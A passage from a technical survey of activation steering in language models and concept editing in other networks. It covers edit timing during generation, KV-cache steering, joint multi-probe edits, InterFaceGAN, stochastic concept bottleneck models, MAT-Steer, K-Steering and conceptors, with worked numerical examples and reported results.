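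A closed-form edit allows a quick check for both mistakes. If the probe is applied to the tensor immediately after the edit, reread at the place where the probe's training data was collected, the score should equal the target, apart from rounding error. If it doesn't, the probe and the edit are using different tensors.

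## Which tokens to edit, and how long an edit lasts during text generation

A chatbot's reply may run to hundreds of tokens, so choosing a site also means choosing which tokens to edit. Whether one edit can influence the whole reply depends on what the model stores from the tokens it has already processed.

For each token, every attention layer computes a key, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The model stores both in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. If we edit a token's hidden state after layer 10, layers 11 and up compute that token's keys and values from the edited state. The keys and values from layers 1 to 10 are already in the cache and don't change.

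The next token starts unedited, and the edit can affect it only from layer 11 onward, through attention to the edited token. An edit after the last layer doesn't change the cache, because no later layer computes keys or values from it, so the edit directly affects only the prediction of the next token.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and one entry, c, of each hidden state represents the concept. It is 0 everywhere until we add 1 to it after layer 10. An attention head in layer 11 averages c over all tokens so far and adds this average to the current token's c. The total determines how strongly the next word expresses the concept.

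| Tokens edited | 1st new word | 2nd | 10th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token only | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Every prompt token | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Every generated token | 0 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Last prompt token and every generated token | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 1.98 |

The model predicts the first new token from the hidden state at the last prompt token, so editing only generated tokens leaves that prediction unchanged. If only the prompt is edited, the effect fades as the text grows. Repeated edits during generation build up, because each new token receives its own edit and also attends to earlier edited tokens.

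The toy model leaves out two things that can make an early edit last longer. A real attention head may keep attending mostly to the edited token instead of spreading its attention evenly. The edit may also change the first word, which then becomes part of the text the model continues.

### A dashboard for the chatbot's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chat window that shows what the model's hidden states imply about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. If the dashboard shows "female", the user can pin the gender to "male", and the chatbot rewrites its answer.

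Chen and colleagues had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given attribute. They used these conversations to train two sets of linear probes on the hidden states of the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B, with each set using a different token. For the reading probes, they appended "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to the conversation and took the hidden state at the last token. For the control probes, they took the hidden state at the last token of the user's message, just before the chatbot replies.

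The edit adds a vector of length 8 along the probe's direction at the 20th through 29th layers. Chen and colleagues repeated it on the latest token at every step until the reply was complete, which is the last schedule in the table above. The shift is the same whatever the probe score, whereas LiSeCo checks the score at each step. Pinning an attribute at "100%" therefore doesn't set any probe to a particular probability.

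Each attribute was tested on 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, under opposite edits, and GPT-4 had to match each answer to its edit. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
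| Edit success, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading accuracy, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

The control probes were better at editing, although the reading probes were slightly better at reading. The difference in editing was at most four questions for any one attribute, but over all 120 questions the control probes succeeded on about 117 and the reading probes on about 105. This difference is unlikely to be luck, since the edits had the same length and covered the same layers.

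Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes did better because they learned from hidden states in which the model was about to respond to many different requests. At the end of the appended sentence, however, the model is always about to name an attribute, and a direction that helps it do that may not be the one it uses when recommending a haircut.

The edits had effects that a user might not notice. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. After an edit towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

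This is good evidence that the choice of training token matters, but it doesn't show that the edit had to be repeated, because Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a single edit. The test also compares two opposite edits with each other, so one of them could have caused most of the difference.

### Which positions carry an effect

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, let training decide where to edit. They gave every layer and token position one multiplier α, and replaced the hidden state h there with

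h(1 + βα).

An α of 0 leaves the hidden state unchanged. At β = 1, an α of 0.5 lengthens the state by half, and an α of −2 reverses its direction. Setting β to −1 reverses the sign of the effect, so an α of 0.5 halves the state's length.

The training objective is for the model to give the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one at β = 1, and the reverse at β = −1. It also aims to change the probabilities of all other words as little as possible and to keep most multipliers near zero. A 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT2-XL requires 912 multipliers, one per token per layer. Learning a separate vector to add at each of those sites would require 1,459,200 numbers.

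The tasks had one-word answers. One prompt contained the claim that the capital of Germany is Paris, followed by a question about the capital. Another had the form "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to". The multipliers balanced flipping the answer against disturbing other words about as well as the added vectors did, while leaving far more sites untouched. The sites that mattered were mainly the candidate answers in the prompt and the last token. In one GPT2-XL example, training strengthened the states at the correct name around layers 15 to 20 and weakened those at the wrong name.

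Stoehr and colleagues trained the added vectors five times on one prompt. The directions differed each time, but the largest changes in length occurred at similar sites, so the location of the edit was more reproducible than its direction.

Multipliers tied to positions cause trouble when a new wording moves the name from, say, the eighth token to the tenth. The dynamic version therefore computes each multiplier from the hidden state itself:

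α = g · h/‖h‖,

where g is a learned vector for each layer, shared by all positions. This amounts to a linear probe that finds the relevant tokens and sets how strongly to scale them. It works on prompts of any length, but it didn't transfer well to new wording. Stoehr and colleagues measured how far the answers' scores fell short of flipping, where 0 means that they always flipped. On test prompts with the familiar wording, the average shortfall was 0.30 for the dynamic version, 0.12 for added vectors and 1.57 for fixed multipliers. With a new template of the same length, it rose to 2.10, 2.16 and 2.66.

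Stoehr and colleagues expected the position-bound vectors to do worse than they did. They suspect that most of the steering happens at the last token, which has the same role in every template. This makes sense for one-word answers, but in a longer reply each new word comes from a new last token.

### Editing only the beginning

ActAdd, a baseline in several experiments described earlier, edits the start of the prompt. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run two short texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model up to a chosen layer, padding the shorter one to match the longer, and subtract the hidden states position by position. They multiply the differences by a strength and add them to the hidden states of the first tokens in the user's prompt. If the longer text has three tokens, the method edits three tokens, and later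 tokens can attend to the edited states.

With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank space, GPT2-XL mentioned weddings in over 90% of continuations when edited at the best layer, compared with about 2% without the edit. Edits toward other goals worked less well. In OPT, the "Love" minus "Hate" approach raised the share of negative film reviews that the model continued positively from 44.5% to 56.4%, but it also raised the text's perplexity from 9.4 to 21.0. In Llama 3, ActAdd reduced average toxicity only from 0.114 to 0.108.

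A topic is probably an easy case for an early edit, since one mention of a bride makes further wedding words more likely even without further edits. Changing the language was much harder. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B using the difference between its attention outputs after example answers in the desired language and after examples in English. They computed a separate vector for each step of the answer, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it to every attention head. The table shows the results when they asked in English for two types of desert biome and steered towards Italian. The last column gives the increase in perplexity over the same model prompted with Italian examples.

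| Schedule | Answer | Extra perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| First step only, α = 1 | English, starting "Due to the arid climate" | 26.75 |
| Every step, α = 1 | Fluent Italian, starting "Due tipi di biomi" | 2.57 |
| Every step, α = 4 | Italian words that make no sense | 5.09 |
| From α = 1 down to 0 | Fluent Italian, starting "Due tipi di biomi" | 2.33 |

The single edit produced an Italian word, "due" ("two"). But "due" is also an English word, and without further edits the model continued in English. Across the test set, editing only the first step almost never changed the language. It scored well only for safe and formal answers, which Mistral tends to give anyway.

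Zhu and Zhu (2026) judge short edits more favourably in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four. They tested it on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and writing the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or as plain text. Short edits often kept much of the effect of editing every token, and did less damage to the models' scores on general knowledge or mathematics.

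A single edit can be enough to produce a refusal. In one example, the edit made the model begin with "Sorry", and the model then refused without further edits. The effect of a single edit on the formatting tasks is more surprising, because the model has to reason through the problem first and writes the final answer many tokens after the edit.

The comparison may slightly favour short edits because Zhu and Zhu tried only four additive strengths, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. An edit at every token works over a narrower range of strengths, so its best strength could easily lie between two of these. Editing every token also gave stronger control in some cases.

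### One strong edit or many weak ones

Zhu and Zhu analyse why changing one token can have the same effect as lengthening the prompt. Suppose the last prompt token has an attention weight of 1 and a value of 2, and the rest of the context has a total weight of 4 and a value of 0. Adding an instruction token with a weight of 3 and a value of 6 makes the attention head's output (1 × 2 + 3 × 6)/8 = 2.5. Changing the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 5 gives the same output without the instruction, since 4 × 5/8 = 2.5.

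A suitable edit provably exists if some direction in the hidden state changes the token's attention weight without changing its value. This result covers a single layer with all other states held fixed. The edit matches the instruction for the current token, but the match generally gets worse as later tokens attend with different queries. Longer prompts also tended to be harder to match.

The same analysis gives an exchange rate between the number of edited tokens and the strength of the edit. If a weak edit of strength λ covers a set of tokens with attention weights aᵢ, the matching strength at token j alone is approximately

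β = λ Σaᵢ / aⱼ.

With λ = 0.1, β is 12.8 if attention is spread equally over 128 tokens, and 0.2 if token j gets half the attention. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by this formula produced the closest match to editing every token among the strengths tested. But a close match may not be desirable, because it can reproduce the damage from editing every token along with the benefit.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) shows that the usable strength of an edit depends on the schedule. It set a maximum strength for each choice of tokens, based on when the text became corrupted.

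| Tokens edited | Maximum strength, Gemma | Maximum strength, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| Every generated token | 50 | 80 |
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Every token | 3 | 3 |

In LLaMA, an edit strength that is safe for one prompt token is about 27 times too high when applied to all tokens. Oddly, editing every generated token was no riskier than editing one prompt token, while editing the whole prompt was far riskier. This may be because the model needs an intact record of the question. Many models also direct surplus attention to the first token, so an edit there could disturb everything after it.

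### Adjusting the strength as the text grows

Repeated edits may become unnecessary once the text itself expresses the concept. The fourth schedule in the Italian example uses this idea. For an answer of at most M tokens, the strength at step i is

αᵢ = α_max (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1)).

With α_max = 2 and M = 101, the strength is 2 at the first step, 1 at the 51st and 0 at the last. In experiments by Scalena and colleagues, reducing the strength this way kept the effect of a constant strength with less loss of fluency. Strong settings still harmed fluency when steering formality or safety. The rate of decline also depends on M, not on what the model has written.

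Their dynamic method measures at each step whether an edit is still needed:

1. Compute the next-word probabilities without an edit and with a strong one (α = 2).
2. From each list, keep the most likely words that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 40%, and combine the two sets.
3. Rescale both lists so that each adds up to 1 over the combined set.
4. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and use it as the strength, up to a maximum of 2.

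Suppose that at the start of the answer, the unedited model gives "Two" a probability of 90% and "Due" 10%, and the strong edit reverses these figures. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76, so the method edits with α = 1.76. After "Due tipi di", both versions may rank "biomi" first, with a probability over 40%. The combined set then contains only that word, so the divergence is 0 and the method makes no edit.

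The strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. For language, it dropped as soon as the answer contained a few complete words of the target language. This explains why editing only the first step failed in the Italian example. The model needed the edit until it had written a few more unmistakably Italian words, but not for the whole answer. The method requires extra computation because each token needs one run without the edit, one with the strong edit and usually a third at the chosen strength. Scalena and colleagues tested only Mistral 7B.

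A fixed cutoff avoids those extra runs. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared their one- and five-token edits with longer schedules whose strength declined or adapted as the text grew. The longer schedules gave more control in several settings, but didn't consistently beat the short ones on both control and accuracy.

### Editing the cache directly

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, leave the hidden states alone and change the stored keys and values. They wanted small models to reason step by step. They first ran prompts whose worked examples included reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only answers, and averaged the differences between the keys and between the values at the last token. To steer a new prompt, they let the model read it and then changed the stored entries for one token at every layer:

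K* = K + cᵏSᵏ and V* = V + cᵛSᵛ,

where Sᵏ and Sᵛ are the average differences and cᵏ and cᵛ are strengths. After that, the model writes its answer without further edits. A small detail of timing matters here. The model predicts the first word while it processes the last prompt token, before anyone can change that token's cache entry. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, so that the first word can already depend on the edited entry.

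One argument for editing the cache instead of the hidden state is that cache edits are safer to make at every layer. A hidden-state edit after layer 5 carries into layer 6, where another edit adds to it. Cached entries don't pass through later layers, so edits to them can't compound in this way. However, new tokens still read an edited entry at each layer, and the effects of those reads can add up.

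The edit clearly affected whole answers. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 297 tokens on average with it, compared with 156 without it and 175 when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Accuracy changed less. Across six models and four sets of questions, the cache edit beat the unedited model in 20 of 24 cases, a conventional steering method that edits throughout generation in 19, and the "step by step" prompt in only 13. Generation with the cache edit took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as with the unedited model, while the conventional method took about 15.

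The method of Belitsky and colleagues is only partly robust to the choice of strength, though they describe it as robust. Llama-3.2-1B answered 53.7% of science questions correctly without an edit. With an edit, accuracy peaked at about 55% with cᵛ near 6 but fell below 52% beyond 8, so a strength somewhat too high was worse than no edit.

Editing keys takes more care than editing values. The best key strength in that experiment was only 0.3. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), editing both keys and values at a strength of 1 cut the share of coherent answers to 27%, whereas editing only the values worked and kept all answers coherent. Many models rotate each key, but not its value, by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a key difference measured at one position may not fit another. Editing the values in the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing them in all layers.

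### What carries an edit through a long answer

An edit can influence later words through the cache or through the text it has already changed. Zhu and Zhu leave open which of these sustains the effect of their short edits, and whether the edit might also switch the model into a lasting internal state.

*VERS* (2026) measured the influence of the cache separately. Its method steers reasoning models only at paragraph breaks, about 3% to 5% of tokens. The study ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens in total) through the model twice with the same words, once with the edits and once without. Any difference at an unedited token must then come from the cache. These differences were very small, so the edits here must have worked mainly by changing the words written at the edited points, which the model then continued.

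The same study checked 120 maths questions with answers of up to 6,144 tokens. The effect didn't fade over the course of an answer, and repetition fell. Fresh edits at each paragraph break can explain the steady effect, and the long unedited stretches between them may explain why no damage accumulated.

Editing every token is riskier than editing only some. In one of the steering tests in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 23.0 without edits, 27.2 with edits at 20% of tokens, 33.5 at 50% and 48.6 at all of them. Repetition also rose with the share of tokens edited. But when two judge models compared the steered answers with unsteered ones, they preferred the steered answer about 40% of the time, whether the edits covered 20% of tokens or all of them. Sparse edits evidently made the text more fluent without making the answers much better.

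*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether later layers quickly turn an edit into a lasting state that no longer depends on the added vector. The study added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping whatever the layers in between had computed from it. In all 14 cases, from a Qwen and a Llama model, the intended effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at about layer 18 or above. This makes an early switch to a self-sustaining state less likely, at least for the study's word tasks, but the test covered layers within one pass, not successive tokens.

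To separate the cache's effect from the text's for a particular edit, one can generate the first 20 words with the edit, discard the cache, and have the unedited model reread the prompt and those words and continue. If the continuation still shows the concept, the text is enough to sustain it. If the concept disappears, it depended on the edited cache or on repeated edits, and a chat program that clears its cache between turns would have to make the edit again.

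## Changing several concepts at once

A radiologist may want to correct edema and pneumonia in the same X-ray, or to correct edema while leaving pneumonia unchanged. Computing one edit per concept and adding the edits gives the right scores only if the probe normals are perpendicular.

Suppose one probe has w₁ = (1, 0) and another has w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The shortest edit that raises score 1 by 2 is (2, 0), but it also raises score 2 by 1.2. Undoing that with a step along w₂ lowers score 1 by 0.72. Alternating between the probes converges, because each round leaves 36% of the previous error, but solving for both scores together is quicker. An edit of (2, y) raises score 1 by 2 whatever y is, and it leaves score 2 unchanged if 1.2 + 0.8y = 0. The solution is (2, −1.5), which has length 2.5.

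When one score has to stay fixed, the length of the edit is the wanted change divided by the sine of the angle between the normals. If the cosine of that angle is 0.6, the sine is 0.8, and a change of 2 needs an edit of length 2/0.8 = 2.5. If the cosine is 0.95, the sine is only 0.31 and the length rises to 6.4. Alternating between the probes would then take about 45 rounds to bring the error below 1%.

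The table compares the two approaches for the original pair of probes.

| Wanted changes in scores 1 and 2 | Changes if we add the separate edits | Joint edit | Length of joint edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and 0 | +2 and +1.2 | (2, −1.5) | 2.5 |
| +2 and +2 | +3.2 and +3.2 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| +2 and −2 | +0.8 and −0.8 | (2, −4) | 4.5 |

Adding separate edits overshoots when both scores should rise and undershoots when they should move apart.

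### The joint solution for many probes

For K linear probes, stack the probe normals as the rows of a matrix W and the wanted score changes in a vector Δ. The edit must satisfy Wδ = Δ. As with a single probe, the shortest edit has no part perpendicular to the normals, so it is a weighted sum of them, δ = Wᵀa. Substituting this gives WWᵀa = Δ, and therefore

δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Δ.

The matrix WWᵀ contains the dot product of each pair of normals. It has only K rows and columns, so inverting it takes little compute even when the hidden state has thousands of entries.

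The solution becomes unstable when two normals are nearly parallel. If the estimate of w₂ is off by a small angle, the score that should stay fixed moves by about that angle (in radians) times the length of the edit. A 2° error moves it by 0.09 when the cosine between the normals is 0.6 and by 0.22 when the cosine is 0.95.

Some combinations of score changes are impossible. If w₃ = w₁ + w₂, the change in score 3 always equals the sum of the changes in scores 1 and 2, so no edit can raise both while holding score 3 fixed. In that case, WWᵀ has no inverse. It also has no inverse whenever there are more probes than entries in the hidden state, and it is close to singular when two probes detect almost the same concept.

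A penalty replaces the exact demand with a compromise. Minimising ‖δ‖² + λ‖Wδ − Δ‖² gives

δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹Δ,

which exists for every request. With a cosine of 0.95 and λ = 10, the edit that should raise score 1 by 2 and hold score 2 shrinks from 6.4 to 2.3, but it raises score 1 by only 1.3 and lets score 2 rise by 0.6. Penalised gradient descent makes the same kind of compromise when its loss includes the current readings of the concepts nobody has corrected.

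### Holding other concepts fixed or letting them follow

Whether to hold the other concepts fixed depends on the question. A radiologist who asks what the network would predict if only edema changed needs them held fixed. If she is instead correcting the network because it missed edema, her correction is evidence about the other concepts, and their values should probably change too, since patients with edema are more likely to have an enlarged heart.

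The plain closed-form edit does neither. It moves the second score by an amount that depends on the angle between the probe normals, and this need not match how the two concepts vary together in patients. The covariance-aware edit does match it. If that edit changes score 1 by c, score 2 changes by

c × Cov(s₁, s₂) / Var(s₁),

which is what a linear regression of score 2 on score 1 would predict. If the edema score has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1.6 with the score for an enlarged heart, raising the edema score by 3 raises the other by 1.2.

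With several probes, the covariance-aware edit is δ = ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹Δ, where Σ is again the covariance of the hidden states. A user can hold a concept fixed by giving it a row in W and a wanted change of 0. A concept with no row changes along with the edited ones, according to its correlation with them. Here too, holding a concept fixed makes the edit longer. If its score has a correlation of ρ with the score being changed, the edit's length in standard deviations grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.95 that factor is 3.2, and few real inputs will resemble the result.

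### Editing one attribute of a face

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used a method called InterFaceGAN to hold attributes fixed in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which builds a picture of a face from a latent code of 512 random numbers. They generated 500,000 faces and used an attribute predictor to score each for age, gender, smile, pose and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they then trained a linear classifier on latent codes from the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces.

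Moving a code along the age direction made many faces look more male as well as older. Age, gender and eyeglasses were correlated with one another, while pose and smile were nearly independent of the other attributes.

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between normals | Correlation in generated faces | Extra length needed to hold one fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 | 15% |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 | 8% |
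| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 | 17% |

The cosines and correlations are similar because the entries of the latent code are independent and have equal variance, so Σ is the identity matrix and the plain edit is the same as the covariance-aware edit. Ageing a face therefore also makes the changes that usually accompany age in the generator's faces. These changes partly reflect the training set, where older men are more likely to wear glasses.

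To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, Shen and colleagues move the code along

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the normals scaled to length 1. For the toy probes this is (0.64, −0.48), a shortened version of the joint solution (2, −1.5). Anyone who switches to the new direction without lengthening it will get a weaker edit, since a step of the same strength raises score 1 by only 64% as much.

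Holding several attributes fixed requires subtracting the projection onto the whole subspace that their normals span, as Shen and colleagues do. Subtracting the projection onto each normal one by one gives the wrong direction if the normals aren't perpendicular to each other. For eyeglasses with age and gender held fixed, the resulting direction would lower the age score by 0.25 and the male score by 0.19 per unit of strength. The correct direction needs an edit only 19% longer than the unconstrained one.

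In the example pictures, faces aged without becoming male and gained glasses without ageing. The method failed in W, a second latent space of the generator StyleGAN. There the age direction was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so the subtraction barely changed it, but ageing a face still added glasses. Perpendicular probe normals therefore don't guarantee that edits will have separate effects on the output.

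Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, checked for such side effects by editing 2,000 faces along each direction and rescoring all five attributes. In the older generator, PGGAN, adding glasses made faces look much older, but ageing faces barely changed their glasses scores. The cosine between the two directions is the same whichever one is edited, so it can't predict this difference. The difference may be partly because few faces from this generator wear glasses, so a small push towards glasses leaves most faces without them. A table of every edit's effect on every attribute is worth making for any set of concepts, because it shows changes in the output instead of the geometry of the probes.

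### Spreading a correction: stochastic concept bottleneck models

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept leaves the rest unchanged. A user who tells the bird classifier that a warbler is mainly yellow must separately correct its crown, belly and wings. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model that makes the related changes itself. For each image it predicts an average μ for every concept score, plus a covariance matrix Σ for the scores. (This Σ describes uncertainty about the concepts in one image, not the spread of hidden states across a data set.)

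When a user sets the scores of some concepts S to new values η′, the averages for the remaining concepts R become

μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S),

where Σ_RS holds the covariances between the two groups and Σ_SS those within S. This is the regression rule from above, extended to several corrections at once. The variances of the remaining scores shrink too, because the correction has made them less uncertain.

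Koh and colleagues' rule, which sets the new values η′ to the 95th percentile for "present", can backfire here. If the model already gives "yellow" a score of 4 and the 95th percentile is 3, confirming that the bird is yellow lowers the score by 1, and the formula then makes every related yellow feature less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the point in the 99% confidence region around the model's prediction that makes the corrected values most likely, without letting any score move away from its correction.

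Changing a single concept always moves its score to 2.58 standard deviations from the predicted average. Suppose the scores for a yellow body and a yellow crown have averages of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The correction raises the body score to 1.58. The crown score rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, to 1.56, which raises the probability of a yellow crown from 38% to about 83%. The crown score's variance falls from 1 to 0.36. The final layer then receives a definite "yes" for the body and random draws from the new distribution for everything else.

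Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the model on synthetic data, bird images and CIFAR-10. Their plots show concept and class accuracy rising more steeply than in rival models over the first few corrections, which are the ones a user with little time would make. Before any correction, the version that predicts a covariance matrix for each image classified bird species with 69.9% accuracy, against 67.7% for a bottleneck model without covariances. An earlier design, which predicts concepts one after another so that each can depend on the previous ones, matched or beat the new model only when nearly all concepts had been corrected, and it took 15 times as long to run.

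Two of these data sets suit the method unusually well. In the bird data, labels are assigned by species, so one correction narrows down the species and therefore all the other labels. In the synthetic data, the concept scores come from a normal distribution with a fixed covariance, as the model assumes. CIFAR-10 is a harder test. When corrections were made in random order on CIFAR-10, the first ones improved the concept predictions but not the class predictions.

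*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a different approach, in which a separate neural network learns to update all concepts after a correction to one. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the covariance matrix to residual variables, which carry information about the image that no named concept covers, so a correction changes these as well. This is closer to editing an ordinary hidden state, where most of the content has no label. However, the 2026 model goes back to the percentile rule, which can push a confirmed concept the wrong way and did worse than the confidence region in tests on the bird data.

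### Merging steering vectors or placing them at different layers

Most work on language models starts with one steering vector per behaviour. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) merged several of these vectors into one, but the merged vector substantially shifted only one behaviour in the intended direction, myopia (favouring short-term rewards). Adding the vectors separately, each at a different place in the model, worked better and reduced the model's general performance only slightly.

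They suggest that separate vectors disturb one another's patterns less. But edits persist in the residual stream, so using different layers doesn't keep them apart. Differences in strength might explain part of the result. If merging means averaging, two perpendicular vectors each lose half their effect, whereas vectors added at separate layers keep their full strength. Testing the merged vector at several strengths would help separate these explanations.

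Some combinations of concepts hardly interfere to begin with. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that the vectors for output language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse) were close to perpendicular, as unrelated directions usually are. Interference is more likely between related concepts, such as two tones of voice.

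### MAT-Steer: a gate for each attribute

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, reduce interference by editing fewer tokens. Their method, MAT-Steer, gives each attribute t a vector θₜ and a gate. The gate is a small linear probe whose output Gₜ(z) lies between 0 and 1. The edited state is

z + Σₜ Gₜ(z)θₜ,

scaled back to the length of z. A token with a gate value of 0.9 for bias and 0.1 for toxicity gets most of the bias vector and little of the other. Since the gate and the vector are separate, the direction that detects a problem need not be the one that fixes it, which is an advantage given the earlier results with probe normals.

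Training brings the distribution of edited states from undesirable answers closer to the distribution of states from desirable ones. Penalties keep the gates nearly closed on states that are already desirable, limit how many gates open on undesirable states, and push the vectors towards different directions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 49.9% to 61.9%, on a toxicity test from 48.1% to 57.6%, and on a bias test from 51.8% to 60.3%. The best rival steering method reached 58.6%, 54.1%, and 58.1%, respectively. In a separate collection of sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 for toxic ones and 0.08 for neutral ones.

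The gates seem to matter more than the angles between the vectors. Removing the penalty on similar directions lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA to 59.7%, while removing the penalty that protects good states lowered it to 57.4%. The toy probes show why making the vectors perpendicular may have a limited effect. The edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet the first still raises the score of the probe (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. To leave a concept unchanged, an edit has to be perpendicular to the direction the model uses for that concept, and being perpendicular to that concept's edit isn't enough.

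Each of the three tests also measures only one attribute, on its own questions, so good scores on all three don't show that any single answer became more truthful, less toxic and less biased. A test on open-ended answers comes closer to showing this, because GPT-4o rated each answer for five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. MAT-Steer had the higher average rating in 55.8% of comparisons with the best rival steering method.

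*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to replicate the three tests with simpler methods on the instruction-tuned version of the model. Its best methods gained about 10 percentage points, similar to MAT-Steer. But the starting scores were very different (89.0% on the toxicity test and 63.0% on TruthfulQA before any edit), so the gains don't show which method is better. Without limits on the steering strength, the simpler methods did worse than a plain difference of means.

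### K-Steering: one classifier for all attributes

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replace the separate vectors with a nonlinear classifier that outputs one score per attribute. Their method, K-Steering, edits the hidden states with one or more gradient steps that raise the average score of the wanted attributes and lower that of the unwanted ones. The classifier doesn't have to be retrained for a new combination of attributes.

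Because of the averaging, K-Steering doesn't solve the joint problem. With the linear scores w₁ = (2, 0) and w₂ = (−0.5, 0.5), a step along their average raises score 1 by 1.5 but lowers score 2 by 0.25. The average score rises, as intended, but one of the two wanted attributes weakens. Solving jointly for an increase of 1 in both scores gives the edit (0.5, 2.5).

Oozeer and colleagues tested combinations of six conversational tones and of ten debating styles in three small models. They compared K-Steering with the average of the vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). For each combination, they used the largest strength at which GPT-4o mini still judged the text coherent. They measured the average gain in the probability of the requested tones using a second classifier on the final layer.

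| Tones requested | Largest possible gain | OLMo 2: CAA | OLMo 2: K-Steering | Llama 3.2: CAA | Llama 3.2: K-Steering | Mistral: CAA | Mistral: K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The second column follows from the fact that the classifier's six probabilities add up to 1. Two tones can therefore average at most 50%, and three at most 33%, while the average without an edit is 17%. Much of the apparent decline with more tones comes from this limit. In OLMo 2, K-Steering achieved 44% of the possible gain for one tone, 63% for two and 54% for three.

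K-Steering had the larger gain in all but one of these comparisons, although the paper says it never lost. The evidence from the generated text is weaker. Oozeer and colleagues picked the 15 combinations on which the classifier measured the biggest difference between the methods, and asked a language model which method's text showed the attributes more strongly. The model's choice matched the classifier's in 10 of them, which is not clearly better than guessing. With three attributes at once, where a joint method should help most, the model chose CAA in three of five combinations. When both methods edited every layer, their scores were about equal.

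K-Steering left accuracy on a small general knowledge test exactly unchanged for one, two and three tones, while CAA usually lowered it slightly. K-Steering's identical scores might mean that its edits did no harm, or that they barely affected such short answers.

### Conceptors: combining matrices with AND, OR and NOT

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, describe a concept by a matrix that records in which directions its example states are large. If R is the average of zzᵀ over the examples, the conceptor is

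C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

and the edited state is βCz, where β sets the strength. In a principal direction where the examples have an average squared size of r, the conceptor multiplies the state by r/(r + α⁻²). With α = 0.1, it keeps 90% of the state in a direction where r is 900 and 20% where r is 25.

Conceptors can be combined like logical statements:

- NOT C is I − C, which keeps what C removes.
- C₁ AND C₂ is (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, which keeps mainly what both keep.
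- C₁ OR C₂ is the conceptor for R₁ + R₂, which keeps what either keeps.

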